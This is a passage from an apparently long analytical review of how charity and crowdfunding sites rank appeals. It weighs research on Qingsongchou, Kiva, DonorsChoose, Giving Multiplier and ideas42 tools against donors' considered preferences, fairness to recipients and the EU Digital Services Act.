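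A surplus is also hard to define because organisers set their own goals. If a site took away anything above the goal, they would have an incentive to set a higher one. In *Is Deservingness Merit-based or Need-based?*, Chen (2023) observed that organisers on Qingsongchou already often raised the target when donations were about to pass it. A page that never exceeds its goal may therefore have plenty of money, while Barber's page seemed so overfunded because its goal was very low.

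### Reasons to think donors got what they wanted

Unequal results, including the gaps between racial groups, can be unfair to recipients without going against donors' wishes. The 23,000 people who gave to Kasson, the young man who lost his sight, may have wanted to help him in particular, since a gift can be a message to one person as well as a payment. Learning that he had already received $500,000 might not have changed their minds. A tenth of the total, $67,500, would have paid for 33 appeals as large as Jim's, but nobody asked the donors whether they would have agreed to redirect it.

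Following the crowd may also be a sensible way to avoid fraud. Brucato and colleagues cite research in which a campaign's total and number of donors reassured people about its quality and credibility. How much reassurance the crowd should provide depends on what its members know. If reactions are independent,

*odds that an appeal is genuine* = *starting odds* × *L*^*n*

where *n* is the number of people who have supported the appeal, and *L* is how many times likelier each of them is to support a genuine appeal than a fake one. Suppose the odds start at 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. Three friends of the patient then give, each of whom is twice as likely to do so if the illness is real. The odds rise to 32 to 1, or 97%. If 100,000 strangers who can't tell the difference give instead, *L* is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1.

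Popularity is therefore good evidence that a neighbour's surgery appeal is genuine, because the first donors know the family. A million views are almost no evidence that a rescue video is genuine, and could even be evidence against it. A person who stages a rescue can choose the most gripping scene, so viewers may react more strongly to a fake than to a real one, which would put *L* below 1. Donations also aren't independent when later donors give because earlier ones did, so the later gifts add to the total without adding information.

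Some sites gather better evidence than likes. According to Chen, Qingsongchou requires photographs, checks medical documents and asks friends and relatives to vouch for the story. Its donors therefore have more reason to trust a popular campaign than viewers have to trust an animal video.

Chen also compared real gifts to 144,000 campaigns on Qingsongchou with choices that no recommender had influenced. To rule out that well-educated patients just have richer friends, Chen compared the same donor's gifts to different patients. On average, a donor gave about 2.4 yuan more (24% of the median gift) to a young adult at one of China's top 30 colleges than to one at a college ranked below 800th. Donors also gave somewhat more when medical expenses were higher.

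In a separate experiment, Chen showed survey respondents 16 made-up appeals from young patients, varying the college and the expenses at random. Respondents had a reason to be honest because their answers had real consequences. They were also more willing to help patients at top colleges and patients with higher expenses. Since no ranking decided which patients they saw, this suggests that the pattern of real gifts comes from donors' preferences rather than the order of a list.

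The site's own ranking also has limited influence on how donors reach campaigns. An industry insider told Chen that WeChat, the Chinese messaging and social media app, brings in more than 80% of donations. Most people arrive through a link shared in a group chat or post. The site's lottery showed that front-page promotion can greatly increase what strangers give to one campaign, but those gifts can still be a small part of all giving.

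People's gifts can match their quick survey answers without either reflecting what they would prefer after thinking it over. Respondents might be uncomfortable if someone pointed out that they were giving more help with chemotherapy to a student at a famous university than to a student at an obscure one. An estimate of donor surplus would still count that preference without adjustment.

The evidence on age is less reassuring. Chen found that donors who supported several campaigns gave 0.6 to 2.2 yuan more to a young patient than to an older one with a similar family background, or 6% to 22% of the median gift. Yet young patients' campaigns raised nearly twice as much in total, so most of that gap must come from the number of people who gave. Donors may prefer to help the young, but young patients' friends may also share appeals more widely online, in which case some of the gap comes from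 more people seeing those appeals.

Financial need mattered much more, relative to college rank, in the survey than in the real gifts. Chen suggests this is because a short made-up appeal contains less information about the patient's illness and finances than a real one. Another possible reason is that respondents saw 16 patients one after another and could compare their bills, which a donor who follows a single link from a friend cannot do. If that explains the difference, reordering appeals would not be enough to change it.

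## Which changes to ranking would serve donors' considered preferences?

A recommender sorts appeals by a score, so changing what the score measures changes which appeals people see. In the invented example of a dog rescue, a surgery and a malaria charity, ranking by reactions or by money raised didn't put the malaria charity first, although most viewers preferred it. Researchers have tried scores based on expected donations, people's feelings about a gift, their stated ideals and fairness to recipients. Most of the evidence comes from simulations and survey experiments, and very little from changes to a working site.

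### Ranking by expected donations

A site that wants to raise as much as possible would rank appeals by

*expected donation* = *chance of a click* × *average gift after a click*

where people who click and give nothing count as gifts of zero. The chance of a click is fairly easy to learn, because the site can see whether each viewer clicked. The average gift is harder, because the site sees gifts only from the people who clicked. According to USC Marshall's *Increasing Charity Donations*, only about one visit in 60 to GoFundMe's campaigns ends in a donation. The reasons people click may also differ from the reasons they give a lot. Income, for instance, predicts the size of a gift but not necessarily the chance of a click.

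People who click also differ from other viewers in ways that no site records. A woman who opens an appeal that people like her usually ignore may have a sister with the illness it describes, and she will probably give more than a typical viewer would. A site that estimates gift sizes only from people who click will therefore overestimate what other viewers would give.

Singhvi and Singhvi (2025), in *Online Learning with Sample Selection Bias*, designed the Sample Selection Bandit to correct this error. A bandit is an algorithm that learns by trying different options and gradually favours those that work. This one uses separate models for clicking and for gift size, and it adjusts the gift model with a method developed by the economist James Heckman. In its simplest form, the method assumes that

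*average gift among clickers* = *average gift if everyone clicked* + *ρ* × *σ* × *λ*

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the hidden reasons for clicking and those for giving more, *σ* is how much gifts vary for reasons the site can't see, and *λ* rises as the click rate falls. Suppose *ρ* is 0.3 and *σ* is $40. If 12% of viewers click on an appeal, the clickers give about $20 more on average than all viewers would. If only 2% click, the difference is about $29. The algorithm estimates this difference for each appeal and subtracts it to compare the two fairly.

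The algorithm also has to decide how often to try appeals it knows little about. It acts on an optimistic estimate of each one and revises that estimate as results come in. Singhvi and Singhvi prove that standard algorithms can keep losing money at a constant rate in this setting, however many visitors they learn from. The new algorithm's total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of visitors, so a hundred times as many visitors would mean about ten times the loss.

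In simulations using invented data and real GoFundMe donations, the method clearly outperformed existing algorithms. Nobody has reported a live test. Appeals that attract fewer people but larger gifts, such as the surgery in the example, would probably benefit. A social media platform would have trouble using the method for appeals that link to another company's site, because it wouldn't have data on the gifts.

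Song and colleagues' *Matching Returning Donors to Projects on Philanthropic Crowdfunding Platforms* reports more detailed results from a simulation based on DonorsChoose, a site for classroom projects. It models what returning donors gain from a gift as partly altruistic, from other people's welfare, and partly egoistic, from personal motives. It estimates that more than two-thirds of donations were mainly egoistic. Egoistic motives mattered most early in a campaign, when its success was uncertain, while altruistic motives helped it reach its funding goal.

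They then simulated a ranking that matched donors to projects each week to maximise total funding. Over the last 14 weeks of their data, it would have increased donations by 2.5%, money reaching projects by 9%, the number of funded projects by 17% and donors' estimated benefit by 15%. Money reaching projects would have grown faster than donations because the ranking directed gifts to projects likely to succeed. If the 9% counts only successful projects, the average funded project would have received about 7% less than before, so the ranking probably favoured cheaper projects.

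Donors did better under this ranking than under one that maximised their own estimated benefit each week, because the weekly rule left out how much they gain later when a project succeeds. *Firing Bandits*, a theoretical paper on sites such as Kickstarter, gives success even more weight. In its model, gifts have no value until a campaign reaches its threshold, and any gifts after that add nothing. A site that followed this model would have stopped promoting Celeste Barber's bushfire appeal once it passed its A$30,000 target.

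But a ranking can raise more money without matching it better to what donors want. Suppose a site raises $1,000 and donors would endorse 60% of it on reflection, or $600. A new ranking raises 2.5% more. If donors would endorse less than 58.5% of the new total, the amount they would endorse falls below $600. The 15% gain in donors' benefit doesn't show whether a ranking serves considered preferences, because the researchers inferred it from choices, which reflect momentary impulses as well as considered values. Dividing motives into altruistic and egoistic doesn't separate the two either, because someone may think for weeks before giving to their old school, or give to a stranger on impulse.

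Better predictions could also spread money more widely. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a field test on Netflix with 8.5 million users. An improved recommender moved viewing from a few superstar titles to a larger number of moderately popular ones, and people watched more overall. The paper's explanation is that a system that has more information about each person's taste relies less on what is popular with everyone.

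The same could happen to viral appeals, but giving sites have much less data to learn from. Kiva is a nonprofit site where people lend $25 or more to borrowers, most of whom have little access to banks. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) used eight months of Kiva's records, which included 853,269 transactions, 113,738 loans and 178,788 lenders. Lenders averaged fewer than five transactions each and loans fewer than eight, and loans leave the site once they are funded. A film stays in Netflix's catalogue long enough for millions of people to react to it, but a family's appeal may end before a recommender has enough data to predict who would care about it.

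A site can also recommend people to give with. *Recommending teams promotes prosocial lending in online microfinance* (Chen, 2016) reports a field test on Kiva in which emails suggesting a lending team made users more likely to join one. Users were more likely to join teams recommended for being nearby than teams recommended for their status. Joining increased lending over the following week, but a week is too short to tell new lending from loans that people would have made later.

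### Ranking by how people feel about a gift

A recommender could instead predict how satisfied each person would be with a gift to a particular charity. *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (Athey, Byambadalai et al., 2022) tested this approach on about 3,000 people. Each participant saw one of eight charities, with its logo and a paragraph from Wikipedia, and rated how "people like you" would feel about a $1,000 donation to it on a scale from −10 to 10.

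The algorithm learned from the first half of the participants. Each participant answered questions about age, politics, abortion and other subjects before seeing a charity. The algorithm then drew 50 random samples from earlier participants' data and used each to build a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions that ends in a recommendation. If 30 of the 50 trees recommended Greenpeace for someone, that person had roughly a 60% chance of seeing Greenpeace. The researchers also gave every charity a minimum chance of being shown, which fell slowly over time, because standard algorithms in earlier simulations had stopped recommending some charities too soon.

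The second half tested the result. Showing everyone Greenpeace, the best single choice, produced an average rating of 4.69. Using the final decision tree to choose a charity for each person raised it to 5.65, a difference of 0.97 (standard error 0.30). Choosing charities at random would have produced about 1.9, so almost three-quarters of the improvement over random choice required no personalisation.

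| Charity chosen for the person | People in this group | Rating compared with Greenpeace |
|---|---|---|
| National Rifle Association (NRA) | 437 | 4.26 higher |
| Black Lives Matter | 461 | 0.31 lower, not a reliable difference |
| Planned Parenthood | 125 | 2.14 lower |
| Greenpeace | About 480 | Same charity |

All of the gain came from the NRA group. The people whom the algorithm matched with Planned Parenthood would have been happier with Greenpeace.

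The researchers had also picked charities that divide opinion, so that personalisation could make a difference. Their pilot experiments included the Salvation Army, which both liberals and conservatives liked. Personalised choices were not reliably better than showing the Salvation Army to everyone, so the researchers left that charity out of the main experiment. On a real site, personalisation may likewise add little where one widely liked charity is available, and more where donors disagree strongly.

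This was a survey experiment in which participants gave no money of their own. Their ratings are closer to considered preferences than clicks are, because they were about the gift rather than the post. But each person saw only one charity and no figures on what $1,000 would achieve. A feed trained on such ratings would favour charities with agreeable names and familiar aims. Participants were also rating how people like them would feel, which may reflect group loyalty more than their own priorities.

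A site could improve on this by asking actual donors some months after they give, once it has told them what the gift paid for. It would get far fewer answers, and charities that report back well would have an advantage over those that do equally good work but write dull updates.

### Ranking by stated ideals

In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) came closest to training a recommender on what people would like to want, though they studied news rather than giving. They showed 898 people 52 social media posts linking to articles and asked how much they actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. They then trained one set of models to predict the actual preferences and another to predict the ideal ones, both using people's reactions to other posts, including whether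 they wanted to read an article now or save it for later.

In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to 42 posts, and the software then recommended each of them one of ten further articles. It chose at random for some people, by predicted actual preference for others, and by predicted ideal preference for the rest. Both personalised methods beat random choice on every measure. The table compares the two personalised methods for the 2,504 people for whom they would have picked different articles. Scores are on a seven-point scale, except in the first row.

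| | Actual preference | Ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Everyone had to read the recommended article before giving their final ratings, so the ratings don't come only from people who were keen on it. People who received recommendations based on their ideal preferences were willing to pay about 19% more for the service. The software tended to recommend personal finance tips when it used ideal preferences and a paternity scandal when it used actual preferences.

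Applied to giving, this method is the most likely of those tested to put the malaria charity ahead of the dog and the surgery. It would help causes that people admire but scroll past, though it would reduce clicks. If the same share of clickers went on to give, and gave the same amounts, a drop from 52% to 40% would cut donations by 23%. Donors would then be better off only if they valued each remaining gift at least 1.3 times as much as before. The ratings for news suggest an increase in value, but nobody has measured that ratio for gifts.

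People may also exaggerate their ideals more when the subject is charity. Few would be embarrassed to say they ideally want less personal finance content, but many might hesitate to say they would rather help a dog than a child. Quick answers about ideals can also be uninformed. If a donor wrongly believes that the best charities are only twice as good as average ones, their answer will reflect that belief, and so will the recommender trained on it. A "save for later" button on appeals could be a simple signal of what people want to support when they are calmer, though it would also collect appeals that they never intend to return to.

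### Ranking for fairness to recipients

Some sites aim to give every recipient a reasonable chance of support, whatever donors prefer. On Kiva, most loans are fully funded within four days, but the rest may not be funded until shortly before their 30-day deadline. *A Performance-preserving Fairness Intervention for Adaptive Microfinance Recommendation*, written by Burke, Ragothaman and colleagues, who include researchers and Kiva staff, describes a live attempt to help these loans.

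Kiva shows loans in themed rows. The team built 30 models, one for each day a loan can be on the site, to predict which loans were least likely to complete their funding that day. The site drew 100 loans at random, favoring those least likely to complete their funding, and put 20 of them in a row called "Spotlighted by Kiva". For 20 days in 2021, some visitors saw this row in second place, while others saw a popular row of loans to groups of borrowers there.

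Logged-in users added loans from the new row to their baskets 38% more often than control users did from the row it replaced. Among anonymous visitors the increase was 126%, from a much lower starting point. The other nine rows showed no statistically significant change, and Kiva kept the new row permanently.

This is the best field evidence that a site can promote neglected recipients without driving away the people who fund them. It doesn't show that more loans were funded, because some people put a loan in their basket and never pay. The strict significance test could also have missed small losses spread over nine rows. And the new row's label sounded like an endorsement, so the wording may have contributed to its success along with the choice of loans.

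Other Kiva studies suggest that fairness can involve a larger tradeoff when lenders have strong preferences. *Smiles in Profiles* (Athey, Karlan and colleagues, 2022; last revised June 2026) found that campaigns with a man's photograph raised about $30 a day less than those with a woman's, a gap of about 25%. A smile appeared in 77% of women's photographs and 33% of men's.

To separate the two influences, the researchers used software to alter one feature of a photograph at a time, then asked 846 people in two survey experiments to choose between borrowers. Smiling or being a woman made a borrower more likely to be chosen. Adding features such as smiles to models of loan repayment did not improve their predictions, so lenders who favour smiling borrowers are apparently not choosing safer loans.

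The researchers then simulated a small lending site with 22 borrowers. In the table, inequality is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every borrower does equally well and approaches 1 when a few receive almost everything.

| Policy | Lenders who fund someone | Inequality among borrowers | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show ten borrowers at random | 64% | 0.59 | Favours women |
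| Favour appealing photographs | Rises most | Rises to 0.74 | Widens |
| Advise borrowers on their photographs | Rises almost as much | Falls substantially | Narrows slightly |
| Give men priority for places | Falls | Falls slightly | Narrows most |
| Show five borrowers instead of ten | Falls | Falls slightly | Narrows slightly |

A recommender trained on funding records would learn roughly the second policy. It would raise more money by favoring borrowers who smile, though few lenders would give a smile as their reason for choosing someone. Ranking borrowers this way is probably both unfair and contrary to lenders' considered preferences.

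Advising borrowers on their photographs works better because it leaves the ranking alone and reduces the differences between pictures. The simulation assumes that three-quarters of the borrowers whose photographs didn't fit the advice would follow it, and the researchers found that only genuine smiles increased funding. A Kiva employee interviewed for *The Many Faces of Fairness* (Smith, Buhayh and colleagues, 2023) raised a more basic objection, that some borrowers may not feel like smiling that day or may come from a culture where people smile less in photographs.

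In other cases, fairness and donors' preferences conflict. Smith and colleagues interviewed 23 Kiva employees and identified four ideas of fairness. Some employees wanted the best outcomes, either the most benefit to borrowers or the least risk to lenders' money. Some wanted equal opportunity for borrowers. Others focused on lenders' judgement of who deserves help, and others on Kiva's duty to follow proper rules.

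One employee had heard lenders say they wouldn't lend to a beauty salon because it didn't feel important. Another said loans in Eastern Europe and parts of Asia took longer to fund than loans in Africa. A site that promotes salons and Eastern European borrowers gives them a fairer chance, but it may serve lenders worse, including those who have thought carefully about where their money does the most good. The reason to promote them anyway is that recipients have claims of their own, whether or not lenders would agree.

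People can disagree even about the direction of a correction. Women have less access to finance in much of the world, which is a reason for Kiva to promote their loans, but on Kiva women's loans already fund faster than men's. In the 2018 study of Kiva's records, Oceania's share of simulated recommendation lists was only about a tenth of its share of the available loans. Proportional representation is one possible standard, but it would give most places in the lists to the regions with the most loans, not to the poorest.

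For *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026) held workshops with nine Kiva employees on how to handle such choices. One employee suggested rotating loans through the best positions, as some farmers' markets do with their stalls. Another worried about "playing God" by telling lenders what is fair. Employees also argued that attracting and keeping lenders is good for borrowers, because lenders who leave stop funding loans. Both studies record the views of staff, who know the trade-offs well but can't speak for lenders or borrowers.

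Fair ranking would fit donors' considered preferences better if donors wanted it. Some might, just as people who imagined running a medical research centre paid more attention to effectiveness than those who imagined giving their own money. The Kiva experiment recorded only what people put in their baskets. A site could also ask its users which loans it should promote, separately from which loans they want to fund.

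### Letting donors choose the order

A site can let each donor choose the ranking objective instead of setting one for everyone. At the Kiva workshops, one employee proposed asking lenders on arrival whether they wanted Kiva to choose for them or to choose for themselves, then showing either recommendations or a full set of filters. This is appealing because a donor who picks "ending soon" or "fewest supporters" has at least decided what should count.

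It is less clear how many people would choose the order themselves. Interviewees told Smith and colleagues that experienced lenders often know what they are looking for, while others feel "paralyzed by the choice" between two people who both need help. One thought most lenders probably don't care how the site arranges its loans and just want to find a story that appeals to them. Kiva can also lend money automatically according to a user's preferences, which suits people who dislike choosing between borrowers. None of these studies tested whether people are happier with their gifts or loans when they choose the order.

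Letting donors choose the order also helps only if the options reflect what they care about. On 4fund, visitors can sort by money, time or latest update, but not by need or by what a gift would achieve. A donor who wants to help people others have overlooked could sort by least money raised, if the site allowed it, but the results would also include new, abandoned and possibly fraudulent campaigns. The default order will matter most where few visitors change it, so a site that offers sorting options still has to decide what the default should be.

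Article 27, one of two rules on ranking in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), covers online platforms, which the Act defines as services that store information from their users and disseminate it to the public. A platform with a recommender must explain in its terms, in plain language, the recommender's main parameters and any options users have for changing them. The explanation must include the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the part of the page where the ranked items appear. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt.

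Article 38 applies only to services that the European Commission has designated as very large, a designation that requires an average of at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These services must offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests or behaviour.

| Service | Article 27 | Article 38 |
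|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram | Applies | Applies |
| GoFundMe | Applies | Does not apply |
| 4fund and betterplace.org | Applies unless they qualify as small | Does not apply |
| Kiva, DonorsChoose and Every.org | Applies only if they have a substantial connection to the EU and don't qualify as small | Does not apply |
| Benevity's workplace software | Probably does not apply, because employers decide who has access | Does not apply |

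GoFundMe would need almost four times its current number of monthly EU users to reach the threshold for Article 38. Whether the smaller sites are covered depends on their staff, finances and European users.

Neither article specifies what a company should maximise. A list sorted by total likes uses no information about the viewer, so it could satisfy Article 38 and still rank appeals entirely by engagement. A newest-first list would also satisfy it, but would favour organisers who post often. Article 27 helps donors who read the terms and researchers who want to compare sites, but a donor who knows that a site counts recent donations still can't tell which campaigns it has pushed down the page. GoFundMe lists its factors without weights, so even a careful reader can't predict the order.

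### Recommenders that learn from the change

Any of these changes could have different effects once the recommender learns from people's responses to the change. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field test in which a large short-video platform tried to encourage people to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group that received the boost, and total use rose by 2.18%. The increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

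Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they wanted. Because it rarely showed them any, it had little data to correct the error. The reminders revealed the demand, and the recommender then showed them more of it.

The experiment didn't study giving, and its percentages don't carry over, but the mechanism could operate in any feed that retrains on engagement. Suppose Facebook spent a week promoting malaria appeals presented by a well-known footballer. Viewers might watch to the end because of the footballer, and the recommender might then show them more football. The week's donations would make the campaign look successful, even though the longer-term change in the feed did nothing for malaria charities.

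The same mechanism could benefit donors. An appeal that the first few viewers ignored may never reach the people who would value it, but a temporary boost gives the recommender evidence it would not otherwise collect. Athey, Byambadalai and colleagues' minimum chance for every charity serves this purpose, and Qingsongchou's lottery in effect does too. A recommender that learns from gifts or later satisfaction has a better chance of using this evidence to find the right donors than one that learns from viewing time.

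The problem doesn't arise on a site with a fixed rule, such as sorting by deadline. Kiva is an intermediate case. An algorithm normally chooses which rows to show, based on how often people add loans from them to their baskets, but the team switched it off for the sessions in the 2021 test. The measured gains therefore don't reflect how the algorithm would respond to lenders' choices. With the algorithm back on, it would rank the row for neglected loans against the others, and the row could slip down the page if lenders lost interest once it was no longer new.

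## Which changes to how people choose would help them give as they intend?

A site can keep its feed in the same order and change what happens when a donor is ready to give. Tom sent $20 to a stranded dog but would have chosen his mother's hospice if he had thought about it for an evening. A site could ask him to name a favourite charity before it shows him any appeal, send him a summary of his year's gifts, or let him put money aside now and pick a recipient later.

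No such design is neutral, because somebody has to write the questions and decide which charities to suggest. Researchers can test whose values a design serves by changing the suggestion and seeing whether donors follow it. If Tom gives to the hospice whatever the site suggests, the preference is his own, but if his choice changes with the suggestion, his gift mostly reflects the designer's values, unless he has thought about it and decided to trust the designer.

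### Half for the hospice, half for malaria nets

In *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching*, Caviola and Greene (2023) start from the idea that donors mainly want to support a cause that means something to them, but also have a weaker wish to do as much good as possible. Having to choose only one of two charities hides the weaker wish, so the researchers let people split their gift between the two.

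In their first experiment, 895 Americans named the charity they cared about most. Most of them then read about a deworming charity that experts consider roughly 100 times as effective as a typical one. Each could give away up to $100 and keep the rest, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen person's decision.

| Options | All to favourite | Split | All to recommended | Average to recommended |
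|---|---|---|---|---|
| One charity or the other | 82.3% | Not offered | 17.7% | $8.23 |
| The same, plus a 50/50 split | 45.6% | 51.6% | 2.7% | $14.51 |
| Favourite or a 50/50 split | 49.5% | 50.5% | Not offered | $13.59 |

Adding the option to split a gift raised donations to the recommended charity by 76%, even though most of the people who would have given that charity everything chose to split instead. Total giving did not differ reliably between the groups, so the recommended charity's gain was largely money that donors' favourite charities would otherwise have received.

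A fourth group could divide the money in any proportion. The median donor in that group gave 75% to their favourite charity, and the recommended charity received $11.96 on average. That average is not reliably lower than with the fixed split, but the group's choices suggest that some people who accept 50/50 would prefer to give the recommended charity a smaller share.

Another experiment tested how much of a gift people would divert from their favourite charity. When a split left the favourite only 10%, 31% of participants chose the split over giving the favourite everything. That figure rose to 46% when the favourite kept 40%, to 59% when it kept 60%, and to 64% when it kept 90%. Most people apparently felt they had done right by their favourite once it had about half, but more than a third still gave it everything when the split would have diverted only 10%.

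People also like splitting their gifts among charities for its own sake. Chan and Feldman found that participants gave about 31% of their money to a less efficient charity that ran several projects, when a more efficient one ran a single project. To separate this habit from an interest in effectiveness, Caviola and Greene asked 227 people to choose among three 50/50 splits, each pairing their favourite charity with a different second one. They described one second charity as highly cost-effective and another as popular, gave the third no extra praise, and assigned these descriptions at random. People chose the split with the "effective" charity 56% of the time, the one with the "popular" charity 21% and the third 22%.

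So donors do seem to value effectiveness, as they did in Caviola and colleagues' side-by-side comparisons. But all three charities in this experiment were highly effective, so the choices depended on the researchers' wording. Caviola and Greene also varied the recommended charity's field, and its gain did not differ significantly between global poverty, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. Few people would rank such different causes equally after an evening spent comparing them, so although the donors wanted to give effectively, they were following the researchers' choice of cause.

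### What happens to $100 on Giving Multiplier

Caviola and Greene opened a public donation site, Giving Multiplier, in November 2020. A donor names any registered American charity as a favourite, picks a second charity from a short list recommended by experts, enters a total, and moves a slider to divide it between the two. The site adds matching money at a rate that rises as more goes to the recommended charity. Before paying, the donor can redirect the recommended charity's part to the fund that pays for other people's matches.

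According to the EA Forum's *Giving Multiplier* entry, last edited in October 2024, the match ranges from 9% to 90%, and the donor has to give at least 10% to a recommended charity. Suppose the rate rises in proportion to that share, and the site divides the match the same way as the gift. If *x* is the share that goes to the recommended charity, then

*favourite receives* = $100 × (1 − *x*) × (1 + 0.9*x*)

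| Tom's split of $100 | Match | Hospice receives | Malaria charity receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the hospice | $0 | $100.00 | $0 |
| $90 and $10 | $9 | $98.10 | $10.90 |
| $50 and $50 | $45 | $72.50 | $72.50 |
| All to the malaria charity | $90 | $0 | $190.00 |

On these assumptions, the hospice never receives more than $100, so the match gives Tom no reason to split his donation if he cares only about the hospice. But the match does reduce how much the hospice loses if he splits. With an even split, the hospice loses $27.50 and the malaria charity gains $72.50.

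However, the $45 came from earlier donors, out of the part of their gifts meant for recommended charities. If it would otherwise have gone straight to those charities, and Tom would have given his whole $100 to the hospice, the total is $145 either way, and the split only moves $27.50 from the hospice to recommended charities. The site explains its matching system and makes donors confirm that they understand it. Caviola and Greene say in *Giving Multiplier after 14 months* that they require this because the added impact may differ from what donors would at first assume.

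Matching changes how people divide their donations. In an experiment with 421 people, Caviola and Greene offered matches of 5% for giving everything to their favourite charity, 25% for an even split and 50% for giving everything to the recommended charity. Average gifts to the recommended charity rose from $17.77 to $27.47, and the share of people who gave it everything rose from 13% to 28%. The match cost $3.73 per person and brought in $9.70 more for the recommended charity, so a supporter of that charity could get it more money by funding matches than by giving to it directly.

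But when a match changes a donor's choice, we may not learn what the donor values. GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, tested matches in its fundraising emails. People offered any match were three to five times as likely to donate as people offered none, but increasing the size of the match made no significant difference. If donors had been working out what their money would achieve, a larger match should have attracted more of them. Tom may likewise move the slider because he is offered a bonus, even if he feels no differently about malaria.

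By the end of 2021, Giving Multiplier had raised more than $1.5 million from 3,450 donations. Among donors who agreed to let the researchers use their data, the median gift was $100 and the median share for the recommended charity was 60%, compared with the 25% people chose in the experiment without a match. In 73% of cases, donors hadn't heard of the recommended charity, and 65% of the money went to recommended charities that donors said they would not otherwise have supported. About 38% of donations included a contribution to the matching fund, and these contributions covered the fund's costs.

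The site had no control group, and its visitors were unusual in that many came from podcasts about science, happiness and meditation. Caviola and Greene report that Reddit and Twitter brought very few donations "despite many thousands of likes, upvotes and website visits". This is another case in which reactions predicted donations poorly, and it suggests that far fewer people would use a slider added to an ordinary social feed than one offered to podcast listeners.

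Giving Multiplier has grown modestly. It counts $6.07 million from 15,322 donations up to June 2026, and $3.87 million (64%) of that went to recommended charities. About $1.9 million of the total arrived after June 2025. GoFundMe raised more than a thousand times that amount for nonprofits between July 2025 and June 2026.

Asking someone like Tom for a favourite charity before showing him any appeal may help as much as splitting the gift. He has to recall a charity, and he is more likely to think of the hospice than of a dog he saw once. But people who spend hours in a feed may still recall whatever it showed them last. Neither the experiments nor the site's data show whether donors who split their gifts were still glad about it months later.

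### Looking back over a year of gifts

In *Building Better Giving Tools*, Fischer, Parbhoo and colleagues (2022) tested two planning tools for ideas42, a nonprofit that applies behavioural science. One, a personal giving review, summarises a donor's past gifts by cause and recipient, compares them with a benchmark such as the previous year, and invites the donor to set a goal or give again. The review is meant to help donors see a whole year's giving at once and notice if it doesn't match their priorities.

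In an online test, 67% of 208 people found the review relevant to them. It appealed most to people who already gave regularly and were satisfied with their giving, who presumably have the least to correct. In February 2021, Pinkaloo, a company that provides charitable accounts through employers and banks, added a version of the review to its account dashboard, but account holders mostly ignored it when they logged in to make grants.

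The controlled test was narrower than a full review. In May 2021 Fidelity Charitable, which manages charitable accounts, emailed donors who had supported environmental groups in 2020. One version called the donor an "Environmental Steward", compared the share of their grants that went to the environment with the average for other clients, and named two groups they had supported. The other thanked them for their environmental grants. Both versions included the same links to further resources. Over the next 30 days, 5.25% of donors sent the first version and 4.6% of those sent the second made a grant to an environmental nonprofit.

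That difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044) and amounts to about one extra donor for every 150 emails. The number and average size of grants did not differ reliably. The test also did not measure whether people gave as they intended. The email praised one cause, and more people then gave to that cause. A donor who had come to care more about housing and gave to a shelter instead would have counted as a failure.

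If a feed influenced Tom's past gifts, reviewing them could also reinforce that influence. His summary would list the dog and might call him a friend of animals, and he might then give to animals again because he seems to be that kind of donor. It would be better to ask Tom what mattered to him before showing him the record, so that he could compare the two. One donor told the researchers, "there are things that I value that I don't regularly give to", and a list of past gifts can't show those.

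### A quiz and a monthly suggestion

The other tool is a subscription. A donor takes a short quiz about causes and types of organisation, then receives regular emails suggesting nonprofits that fit the answers. Designers can ask the donor to approve each gift or make each gift automatic unless the donor opts out. In the online test, sign-up rates for these two versions did not differ reliably.

Charity Navigator, an American site that rates charities, ran a version of the tool about racial equity between April and July 2021. People could take the quiz or pick one of five areas, and 80% of those who clicked through took the quiz. Fischer and colleagues report that people were 6.2 times as likely to donate in the five days after using the tool as in the three months before.

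This comparison has no control group, and people tend to use a charity-finding tool when they are about to give. In the earlier online test, 58% of people interested in signing up were already looking for new nonprofits to support. Fischer and colleagues reply that Charity Navigator's other emails on similar topics had caused no such spike. This makes it less likely that the email's topic alone explains the increase, but it doesn't show what the same people would have given without the quiz.

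The samples were small. Of 15 donors, 14 (94%) said they were very or extremely satisfied, and 14 of 23 (61%) gave to an organisation new to them. Donors who took the quiz rated the fit between their gifts and their values at 3.9 out of 5, compared with 2.4 for those who only picked an area. But donors chose whether to take the quiz, so those who did may have been more thoughtful or enthusiastic from the start.

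Charity Navigator did randomise the follow-up emails. About 400 people received one new suggestion a week, and about 400 received the same list of five every week. Overall donation behaviour did not differ significantly, but the people who received one suggestion at a time made twice as many gifts to the recommended nonprofits. The email schedule therefore affected which charities received money, although it was unrelated to anyone's answers. This supports suggesting charities one at a time, but it also suggests that a designer can easily redirect gifts without learning anything about the donor.

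The questions a site asks donors can also affect giving. Ein-Gar and Give'on (2022), in *The Influence of Proportion Dominance and Global Need Perception on Donations*, studied sites that ask new donors which causes they care about. People were more likely to donate, and gave more, when they could choose only a few causes than when they could choose many.

A quiz like this can show that Tom cares about end-of-life care, but someone else decides which hospices he hears about. Nowicki's *What Type of Giver Are You?* explains that ideas42's team compiled the recommendation lists by hand and that the pilots lasted only one or two months. It is unknown whether donors keep supporting the charities they discover or return to their old ones when the emails stop.

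### One more charity after the gift

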